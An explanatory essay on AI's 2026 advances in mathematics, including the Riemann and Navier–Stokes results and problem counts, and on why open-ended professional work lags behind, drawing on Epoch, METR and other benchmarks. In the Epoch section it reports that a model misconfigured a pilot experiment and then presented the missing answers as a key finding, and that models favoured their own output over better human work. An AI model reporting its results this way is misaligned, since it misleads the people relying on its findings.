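In most of OpenAI's descriptions of its 2026 work, formalisation in Lean comes last. In August it announced solutions to ten open problems. According to the company's account, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model first found the arguments, using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 at the price of an existing model. People then worked with it to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model formalised each one in Lean only after that. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* adds that company staff helped with the formalisation, but that the system generated the arguments itself.

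OpenAI followed the same order in September with the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to reach the result and another 17, about a sixth of the total, to formalise and check it. OpenAI used a much simpler setup in October. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro.

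Writing proofs in ordinary language had also stopped limiting their length. In May, Castelvecchi reported that models could produce proofs of three or four pages at most, and Luong thought a hundred pages was still out of reach. In October, OpenAI published a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis that is 199 pages long. It was one of the few results that needed more than the standard procedure, and it also has a Lean proof.

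Most of these discoveries therefore did not require a formal search. OpenAI's October announcement gives the computing time and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but it does not describe how the company trained the model. The model may still have learned to write careful prose partly by practising on problems with Lean as the checker, just as a person who has spent a year writing formal proofs may well write better informal ones. If so, Hilton would be right about where the ability came from, even though the finished model seldom needed Lean to find a proof.

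The public evidence about discovery supports the reader who disagreed with Hilton, but nobody outside the companies can settle the argument about training. The question may also matter less for future models than it did for those of 2025, because software can now formalise a new proof in hours. A company can let its model write in prose, translate the results it is unsure of into Lean, and reward only the ones that pass Lean's check.

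A method like DeepSeek's begins with people marking the examples that the grader learns from, so whether prose checking spreads to other fields depends on how far people in those fields agree about what counts as a fault. Mathematicians nearly always agree that a proof has a hole once someone has shown it to them. Programmers often agree about a bug, and lawyers about a contract clause that contradicts another, so graders could plausibly learn to find faults like these. Managers may give the same marketing plan quite different marks without any of them making an identifiable mistake. A grader trained on those marks would learn what managers tend to like, and a second grader could not check which of its criticisms were real.

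## Whether AI mathematics is now superhuman

People who call AI mathematics superhuman may mean any of four things:

1. AI proves theorems faster and more cheaply than people do.
2. It does so across more fields than any one mathematician could master.
3. It proves theorems that nobody had been able to prove.
4. It is better than mathematicians at everything they do, including choosing questions and explaining the answers.

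A pocket calculator is superhuman in the first sense, at arithmetic, but it isn't a mathematician. An AI that was superhuman in the last sense could do every part of a mathematician's job better than mathematicians can. The results of 2026 fall between the two.

### From unit distances to Navier–Stokes

On 20 May OpenAI announced a result that many mathematicians considered AI's most significant so far. It concerned Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points is placed on a flat surface. SBS News' *160년 난제 리만 가설마저 풀어낸 AI…인간 수학자는 번역가로 전락할까* (2026) gives the example of nine points, which make 8 such pairs in a row and 12 in a three-by-three grid. Erdős guessed that for very large numbers of points no arrangement would do much better than a square grid, but OpenAI's model found one that does. Within a week, according to The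 Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026), human researchers had adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture.

OpenAI's ten solutions in August cost only $2,000 in tokens in total, or about $200 per problem, according to the company's statement as quoted by thezvi. It isn't clear whether that total includes attempts at problems the model failed to solve, or how many of those there were. A writer at Understanding AI guessed that the ten were at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI had tried. Leech and colleagues cite a 45% success rate for an earlier OpenAI announcement. If they mean the August announcement, the guess was far too low.

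The Navier–Stokes solution of 8 September was expensive. ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it and puts the cost of computing and electricity at $10 million or more, enough to employ a hundred mathematicians for a year at $100,000 each. A few mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as experts. OpenAI began this work only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one Millennium problem, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. An academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, announced a stronger solution.

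### The October release

OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems, and its release of 6 October covered 372 of them, a success rate of about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and settled special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given.

The most famous of these results is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread out. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, with real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all of them lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along each edge, which narrowed higher up the strip. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most about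 *x*^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the October result limits the error in predicting that number to very roughly 10²¹. The Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹². Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that the October result would have been an instant Fields Medal if a person had proved it.

Another manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, if P ≠ NP, then for many optimisation problems no fast algorithm can give even slightly better approximate answers than standard methods do. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found that the proof introduces a new and bizarre error-correcting code, unlike those specialists had been using, and called it "some alien craziness".

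Other solutions reuse human ideas in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes his trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it himself in several surprising contexts, but wrote that he was stunned to find it in the model's solutions to two problems that seemed to him as far apart as problems could be. Xiaolei Wu saw almost all the major open problems in group theory in the section on that field.

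AI clearly has more breadth than individual mathematicians, who don't publish important results in number theory, group theory, geometry and computer science in the same month. It is harder to tell from a list of AI's successes whether it also beats the best specialist in each field. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, described two occasions when GPT-5.6 Pro solved on its first attempt a problem he had spent considerable time on. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician who had spent a day working with a slightly older model, judged the best models "at least as good as a solid and indefatigable PhD student" in his area, but that doesn't show how they compare with its leading specialists.

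Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each October result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, not counting failed attempts. If each failure cost as much as a success, a solved problem cost about eleven times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000. A university might pay a mathematician that much for a week to a month of work, and many of these problems had been open for decades. Ordinary subscribers can now use AI to solve some open problems too. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website that an 18-year-old student launched on 26 November, where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems. Within days it listed 2,616 as solved, though many were minor questions about number sequences, and in some cases the agent had proved a mistranslated statement.

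AI has sped up proofs more than it has sped up mathematicians' work as a whole. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates a personal productivity gain of only about 50%, even though AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. Finding ideas for theorems and reorganising a paper so that it makes sense still take time, and AI is good at some of these steps and bad at others.

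### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof came six weeks after the October release, and he worked on it with an unreleased version of Claude for nearly all of that time. According to thezvi, Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

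Alpöge says he chose the approach. He wanted to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the real setting where they might also work together. The argument derives from one by Stepanov for function fields, where polynomials replace whole numbers and mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago.

Stepanov's method depends on multiplicity. The polynomial (*x* − 1)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at *x* = 1. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counted with multiplicity. So if you can build one that has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every point you are trying to count, there are at most ten such points. You find multiplicities by differentiating the polynomial. Nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so the method doesn't work for the ordinary primes.

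The simplified setting led to a substitute, a chain of *theta lifts*, which are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each link imitated some multiplicity. Claude proposed √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge expected this to astonish fellow mathematicians, and wrote that there were tens of such moments. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as constructing objects that have to be highly divisible but can't be very large. Similarly, a positive whole number can't be both divisible by 2⁵⁰ and smaller than 2⁵⁰.

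Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that he also admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford University, thought it outrageous to release a proof its discoverer did not fully understand. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University was more admiring. In a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he compared the partnership to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

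Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's abilities, counts a problem in its *open problems* as "solved by AI" only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It refused to count one solution because the people who wrote it couldn't separate their own reasoning from the model's. The Riemann proof would probably fail the same test, since Alpöge supplied the plan and Claude supplied steps that he could not have. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than the October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

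It also doesn't show that people could never have done it. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had been working without AI for almost 12 years on a completely different proof, and released a draft of more than 900 pages on the same day. He considers the draft unfit for publication, but Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps.

### From 17 million lines to six pages

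Checking Alpöge's proof was quick. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026) reports that on 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in it. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files and ran independent checkers. One took about 28 minutes and another a little over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

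Understanding it has been slower. SBS News broke the 17 million lines down by subject and found that 23% was arithmetic and algebraic geometry, 18% was representation theory, and 0.5% was analytic number theory, the field the hypothesis belongs to. Few mathematicians could read all of that even if it were tidy, and Alpöge acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published two much shorter versions. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives their lengths as about 300,000 lines for the more readable one and 76,000 for the more compact, which is less than half a per cent of the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps, although his 265-page exposition still has gaps. Two longer prose versions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages,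 relied heavily on AI, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note on the central mechanism, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes. So the main idea took less than two weeks to reach a form that a mathematician could read quickly. But James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told the BBC that he thought nobody yet fully understood the whole proof, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

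### Counting the solved problems

A few spectacular proofs could be unrepresentative, so it helps to look at problems chosen by a fixed rule. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

Ranking problems by mentions doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what matters, but it doesn't measure difficulty either. Papers mention the Riemann hypothesis partly because so many theorems assume it. AI companies also have good reason to aim at famous problems, so the share of these that were solved may overstate how well AI does on open problems generally. Results on the Erdős problems suggest that it does. SBS News counted 1,221 of them, of which people had solved 340 without AI by 19 November. AI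 had helped with another 72, or 8% of the rest, and had solved 18 of those 72 without human help.

A different ranking gives a figure in between. OpenAI's October results included 90 of the "top 500" open problems on the website ProofAtlas, or 18%. Language models ranked the problems by comparing them in pairs, and ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus.

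djbinder also tested a popular way of explaining the results away, which is that AI mainly finds counterexamples. This would be a narrower skill. To refute a claim about all arrangements of points, a model only has to hit on one arrangement that breaks it, and a machine can try a great many. The unit distance result was of this kind. But among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues' figure for the October release is almost the same, at 78 of the 372, or 21%. If anything, AI is slightly less inclined to counterexamples than people are.

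By autumn 2026, the best models had little trouble with hard problems that experts had already solved, but they still failed on most unsolved ones. Tier 4 is the hardest set of problems with known answers in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the set in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning that its scores no longer separated the best models. Epoch also keeps a collection of 50 unsolved problems, sorted by how significant mathematicians think a solution would be (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026). After OpenAI's August results, Understanding AI's writer counted 3 of them as solved, mostly less interesting ones.

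### The 3,600 problems that stayed open

In the October release, OpenAI's model failed to solve nine in ten problems, but these were open problems, which every mathematician who tried them had also failed to solve. Someone who spent three hours on each of the 4,000 would very likely solve none of the major ones. OpenAI also didn't try especially hard, since it mostly gave the model a single prompt, which told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. More attempts would presumably have solved more problems.

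The success rate also depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, which it has not explained. If it chose ones that looked promising, 9% overstates the model's general ability. Henry Wilton, writing in Proofs and Prompts, argued that no serious scientific discussion of these tools is possible without knowing how the problems were chosen and how often the tools fail. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) adds that OpenAI has not released data on which problems its model couldn't solve. Those data would be the most useful thing the company could publish, because they would show whether the model failed only on the hardest problems or has a blind spot, like KataGo's trouble with rings, that an ordinary specialist would not share.

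Some of the 372 are flawed or not new. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14, and Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers also found passages of nonsense and results that others had already published. These faults lower the count a little but don't affect the results with Lean proofs, which include the 7/8 theorem and the Unique Games Conjecture.

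### Whether solving problems is the point

Many mathematicians would say that counting solved problems misses the purpose of mathematics. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends and that optimising it blindly is now "actively harmful" to the field, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Twenty-eight Fields medallists had published an open letter in September, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed. They warned that AI companies, by using open problems to test their models, could close off lines of inquiry too early, without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

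A mathematician who spends five years failing to prove a conjecture may invent a tool that other people use, or notice a pattern that becomes the next conjecture. If a model proves the conjecture in three hours, those by-products may never appear. Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor at Quanta Magazine, makes this point in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), describing problems as interesting journeys and complaining that AI models "just skip to the end". Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that good conjectures are a limited resource, which mathematicians replenish by struggling with the old ones. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines how progress in mathematics could stall even after AI becomes robustly superhuman at it, though he makes clear that he isn't predicting this.

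Part of the objection is about how AI companies should behave, and it would stand however good their models were. The objection also bears on whether AI is superhuman, because posing questions, building theories and explaining results make up much of a mathematician's job, and AI does them worse. The October papers provide some evidence for this. Moshkovitz found that the Unique Games paper cited irrelevant work, invoked earlier work without saying why it applied, and was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Wilton thought the quality of the write-ups varied wildly. There is also less reason to expect training to have improved these skills as fast as theorem proving, since no exact checker can score an explanation or a choice of question.

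Aaronson rejects the idea that companies should leave open problems alone. He argues that anyone is free to solve them, and that holding back would serve mathematicians' careers more than the public. He also expects people who understand the new ideas to use them in many ways, and this has already begun. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several follow-ups to the October results, including refinements of the 7/8 theorem and an extension of a new bound on the computation needed to multiply matrices from complex numbers to other number systems. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) reaches a result of the same type as the 7/8 theorem by a different method. AI can also help with the reading. When Moshkovitz could not find a clear statement of how well one component of the proof worked, she asked OpenAI's Astra, which assembled one from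 claims scattered across the paper.

These replies answer the fear that a machine's proof is a dead end, but they don't show that AI can decide what is worth proving. Every result, from the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis, answered a question that people had asked. An AI might turn out to be good at asking its own questions, as Arora guessed, but it would take years to find out whether mathematicians still cared about them.

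### How much of Hilton's definition is met

By the end of November, AI was superhuman in the first three senses at proving theorems, although its work on the very hardest problems was not cheap, and it did not work alone on the Riemann hypothesis. It was not better than mathematicians at every part of their work.

Hilton's definition of vastly superhuman mathematics doesn't include choosing the questions, so AI could meet it despite falling short there. The definition requires a formal proof or disproof, within a couple of hours, of any problem that a human mathematician could solve in about ten years. The October results took about three hours of computing on average, which is close to that limit, but most of them lacked a formal proof. The best results go well beyond the required difficulty, since mathematicians had worked on some of those problems for far longer than ten years.

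Nobody has shown that AI can solve nearly all the problems within that ten-year range. The 3,600 failures don't settle the question, because perhaps no mathematician would have solved those problems in ten years either. Tier 4 is better evidence, but it is a small set of questions whose answers a program can check, and the definition requires proofs. The right test is to ask a model to prove theorems that specialists have just proved but not yet published. The First Proof challenge did this in February, but with only ten questions. Until someone repeats it with current models and several hundred questions, the record is equally consistent with a system that can do almost everything a mathematician could do in ten years and one that still misses a fifth of it.

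## How far open-ended work lags behind mathematics, and why

The argument's third premise is that AI progresses more slowly where a machine can't check the work. This is hard to test, because work that is hard to check is also hard to score. A company can use Lean to check ten thousand of a model's attempted proofs overnight, but it has to pay people to judge the model's strategy memos, and those people will disagree.

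### Scores with no common unit

Even reliable benchmark scores wouldn't show how far one field lags behind another. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one extra degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, whereas one extra point on a benchmark may be a small improvement or a huge one. Scores can therefore rank two models without showing how much better one is than the other.

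GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Relative to what people can do, the gap is probably much wider than 25 points, because the mathematics problems are research-level and the computer tasks are much closer to ordinary office work.

Scores for professional work also depend heavily on which tasks the testers use. GDPval, OpenAI's test of knowledge work, is public, so AI companies can tune their models to it. Mercor, a company that sells training data and evaluations, wrote its own extension covering 44 occupations. Five leading models scored 13 to 27 points lower on it than on GDPval. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five on GDPval, 78.6%, and the highest on the extension, 65.3%. The new tasks may be harder, but that alone wouldn't explain why Claude Fable 5 moved from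 last to first.

Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to check, as Wei noted and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Someone has to write down what a good strategy memo must contain before memos can be scored consistently, which makes the task less open-ended. Most published scores therefore probably make the lag look smaller than it is.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

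Epoch AI avoids some of this by having its staff give models tasks they regularly do themselves and grade the results by hand against what they would expect from an employee. When one researcher tried this with his own job in February, AI failed every task. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger trial in October, with six models and 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

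*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work the models produced. It explains that their 65% score doesn't put them 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 put far too much into a single chart, even though it had been given many examples of Epoch's house style.

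In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many ordinary benchmarks into one scale. The index therefore did not reflect a large difference in how well the two models did Epoch's work. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for using models as graders in training.

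The "none on any task" result is less conclusive than it sounds. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining tasks will always look hard. The sample is also small and comes from one research organisation.

### Time horizons, and the tasks METR could not mark automatically

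METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task. Then, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the model's chance of success and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time.

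The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

If *b* is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6 hours 45 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that people can safely hand over 27 hours of work. The estimates also depend on how METR fits the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At the current rate of doubling, though, a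 20% cut equals little more than one month of progress.

Models did much worse on the tasks in the November update that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks, so later models may do better.

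The same split exists within programming. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) reports that software maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark. FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison that November, 49.1%. The two figures measure different things, since the first is a share of changes that had already passed tests and the second is a score on the whole benchmark, but in both cases a careful maintainer wouldn't want a good deal of the working code.

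Naam thinks even the software horizons overstate what AI can do. He cites internal data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, which show much shorter horizons on real work. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. He had no comparable data from Anthropic. Employees also choose which tasks to give AI, so some of the shortfall may reflect their habits rather than the models' limits, but the data point in the same direction as Epoch's results.

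### Freelance jobs and a business

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do work that somebody has already paid for. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $600 each on average. They include architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the AI succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

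When the benchmark came out, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on about 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though The Decoder gives 16.1%. The testers also improved the *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, so some of the gain may come from that. The newer result is from July, before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

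Results were similar for office work in June. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, set 91 tasks in which a model had to sort through thousands of messy files and balance what different people wanted. Fable 5 had the best overall score but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

Running a business is harder to test than any of these. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes an attempt to have Fable 5.2 launch one that would make the writer at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were planning, before the projects went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues, and produced a marketing plan and prices. That is an impressive amount of work from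 one prompt. But as with the café owner's second branch, a year of sales will be only weak evidence of whether Fable chose well.

### Right once and right every time

People judge mathematics and ordinary work by different standards of success, so the same model can look superhuman in one setting and unreliable in the other. A mathematician with Lean needs just one good proof, and if a model succeeds 80% of the time, at least one of four independent attempts will almost certainly produce it. But someone who asks an assistant with the same success rate to pay four bills needs all four paid correctly, and the chance of that is only 0.8⁴, or 41%.

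On Mercor's test of professional work, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of tasks in all four runs. This was the most consistent result, though some rivals solved more tasks at least once (Mercor, 2026). Some models made sense of a confusing set of messages in one run but didn't look for the information in another. ShellBench, which tests everyday errands involving emails, calendars and receipts, used three identical runs per task. GPT-6 Astra came top there too, but passed all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*.

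AI models can be unreliable even at work that is easy to check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. That is about the chance of getting five answers in a row right if each has an independent 97% chance of being right. A person who understands an easy question doesn't run a new risk of getting it wrong each time it is reworded.

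The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the hardest problems a model can solve and hide its failures on easy ones. They built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so its failure rates are higher than a random set of easy questions would give. Still, the famous proofs of 2026 only show what models can do at their best, and most jobs depend on doing easy tasks reliably.

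### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, at a pace that depends mostly on how fast people and organisations change. The gap showed in November, when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis but METR's staff couldn't find one useful evaluation among those that models had designed. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and called for much more work on measuring how they do on such work.

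The counterargument is that skill at open-ended work is also rising fast and merely started lower. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in eight months. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, its best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, and that two later models scored more than 50%.

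Whether the gap is growing depends on the unit used to measure it, and there isn't a good one. In percentage points, the gap has grown. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose by about 93 points in 14 months, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by 13 points in eight months. But that FrontierMath tier is now saturated, so scores on any test with room to improve will appear to be catching up, even if AI is still improving faster at mathematics.

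The lag is slightly better measured in time. The best model scored about 5% on the FrontierMath tier in July 2025, and the best agent scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index a year later, so on raw scores freelance work was less than a year behind. This understates the lag, because ordinary professionals had completed all of the freelance projects, while most mathematicians could not solve the FrontierMath problems. The lag is longer, and has not yet ended, when measured from the point where AI matches a competent professional.

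There is strong evidence that AI is much better at mathematics than at open-ended work, but the evidence that it also improves more slowly at open-ended work is weaker than the word "chasm" suggests. The gap in ability is enough to support Hilton's argument that AI will be superhuman at mathematics while it still can't do most jobs. His estimate that this will last two to five years or more also depends on open-ended skill improving more slowly.

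### Other reasons mathematics came early

Exact checking is only one of the things that make mathematics unusual. It is nearly all text. A problem usually states everything needed to solve it, apart from published mathematics that the model has probably read. A failed attempt costs a little computing time and harms nobody, and nothing has to wait for a cell to grow or a customer to reply. AI companies have also spent heavily on it. Any of these might explain why mathematics came first, and tasks that have some of them and lack others help to separate them:

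| Task | Quick, exact check | All text | Self-contained | Failure is cheap | How AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Beyond people on many problems |
| Translating everyday prose | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Good enough for most uses |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Worse than people |
| Answering questions from a client's spreadsheets | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | Right on all five tries for 62.5% of questions |
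| Loading a simulated dishwasher | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Five dishes racked in 90 trials |
| Designing a protein that binds to a target | Accurate but slow | Mostly | No | No | About 11% of designs work |

Mathematics leads partly because it is text, while some other work is visual. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text. Many Remote Labor Index projects are also visual, so the low score on that test partly reflects weakness at seeing and drawing, which has little to do with whether anyone can check the work. The difference between text and images can't explain the whole gap, though, since strategy memos and philosophical arguments are text too.

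Missing context looks like a bigger part of the lag. The spreadsheet questions have definite answers that are easy to mark, such as what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. The difficulty lies in deciding which numbers to take from the files, and GPT-6.2 Astra got only 62.5% of such questions right on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). UA.News reports that agents on ShellBench overlooked the need to pick up a child from school 79.5% of the time, though that task isn't open-ended either. By contrast, Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2, starting from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and built an operating system that boots on a laptop. That was a far bigger task, but it required no knowledge of a particular family.

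Users complain about this gap too. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. When a model is asked to prove a theorem, it is given the statement, so it doesn't have to guess what the user wants.

A task can be easy to check and still defeat the best models. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports on nine language models that controlled a simulated humanoid robot in November. They got no laundry into the washing machine and placed five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 trials, although all nine earned full marks for walking round a warehouse. Checking whether a plate is in a rack is easy, and in a simulation nothing breaks and nobody has to wait. But each model had only five practice runs per task. Being able to check a task makes training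 possible, but somebody still has to do the training. Once they do, progress may be fast. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, although Anthropic says the newer model was better at robot tasks it had never explicitly trained on.

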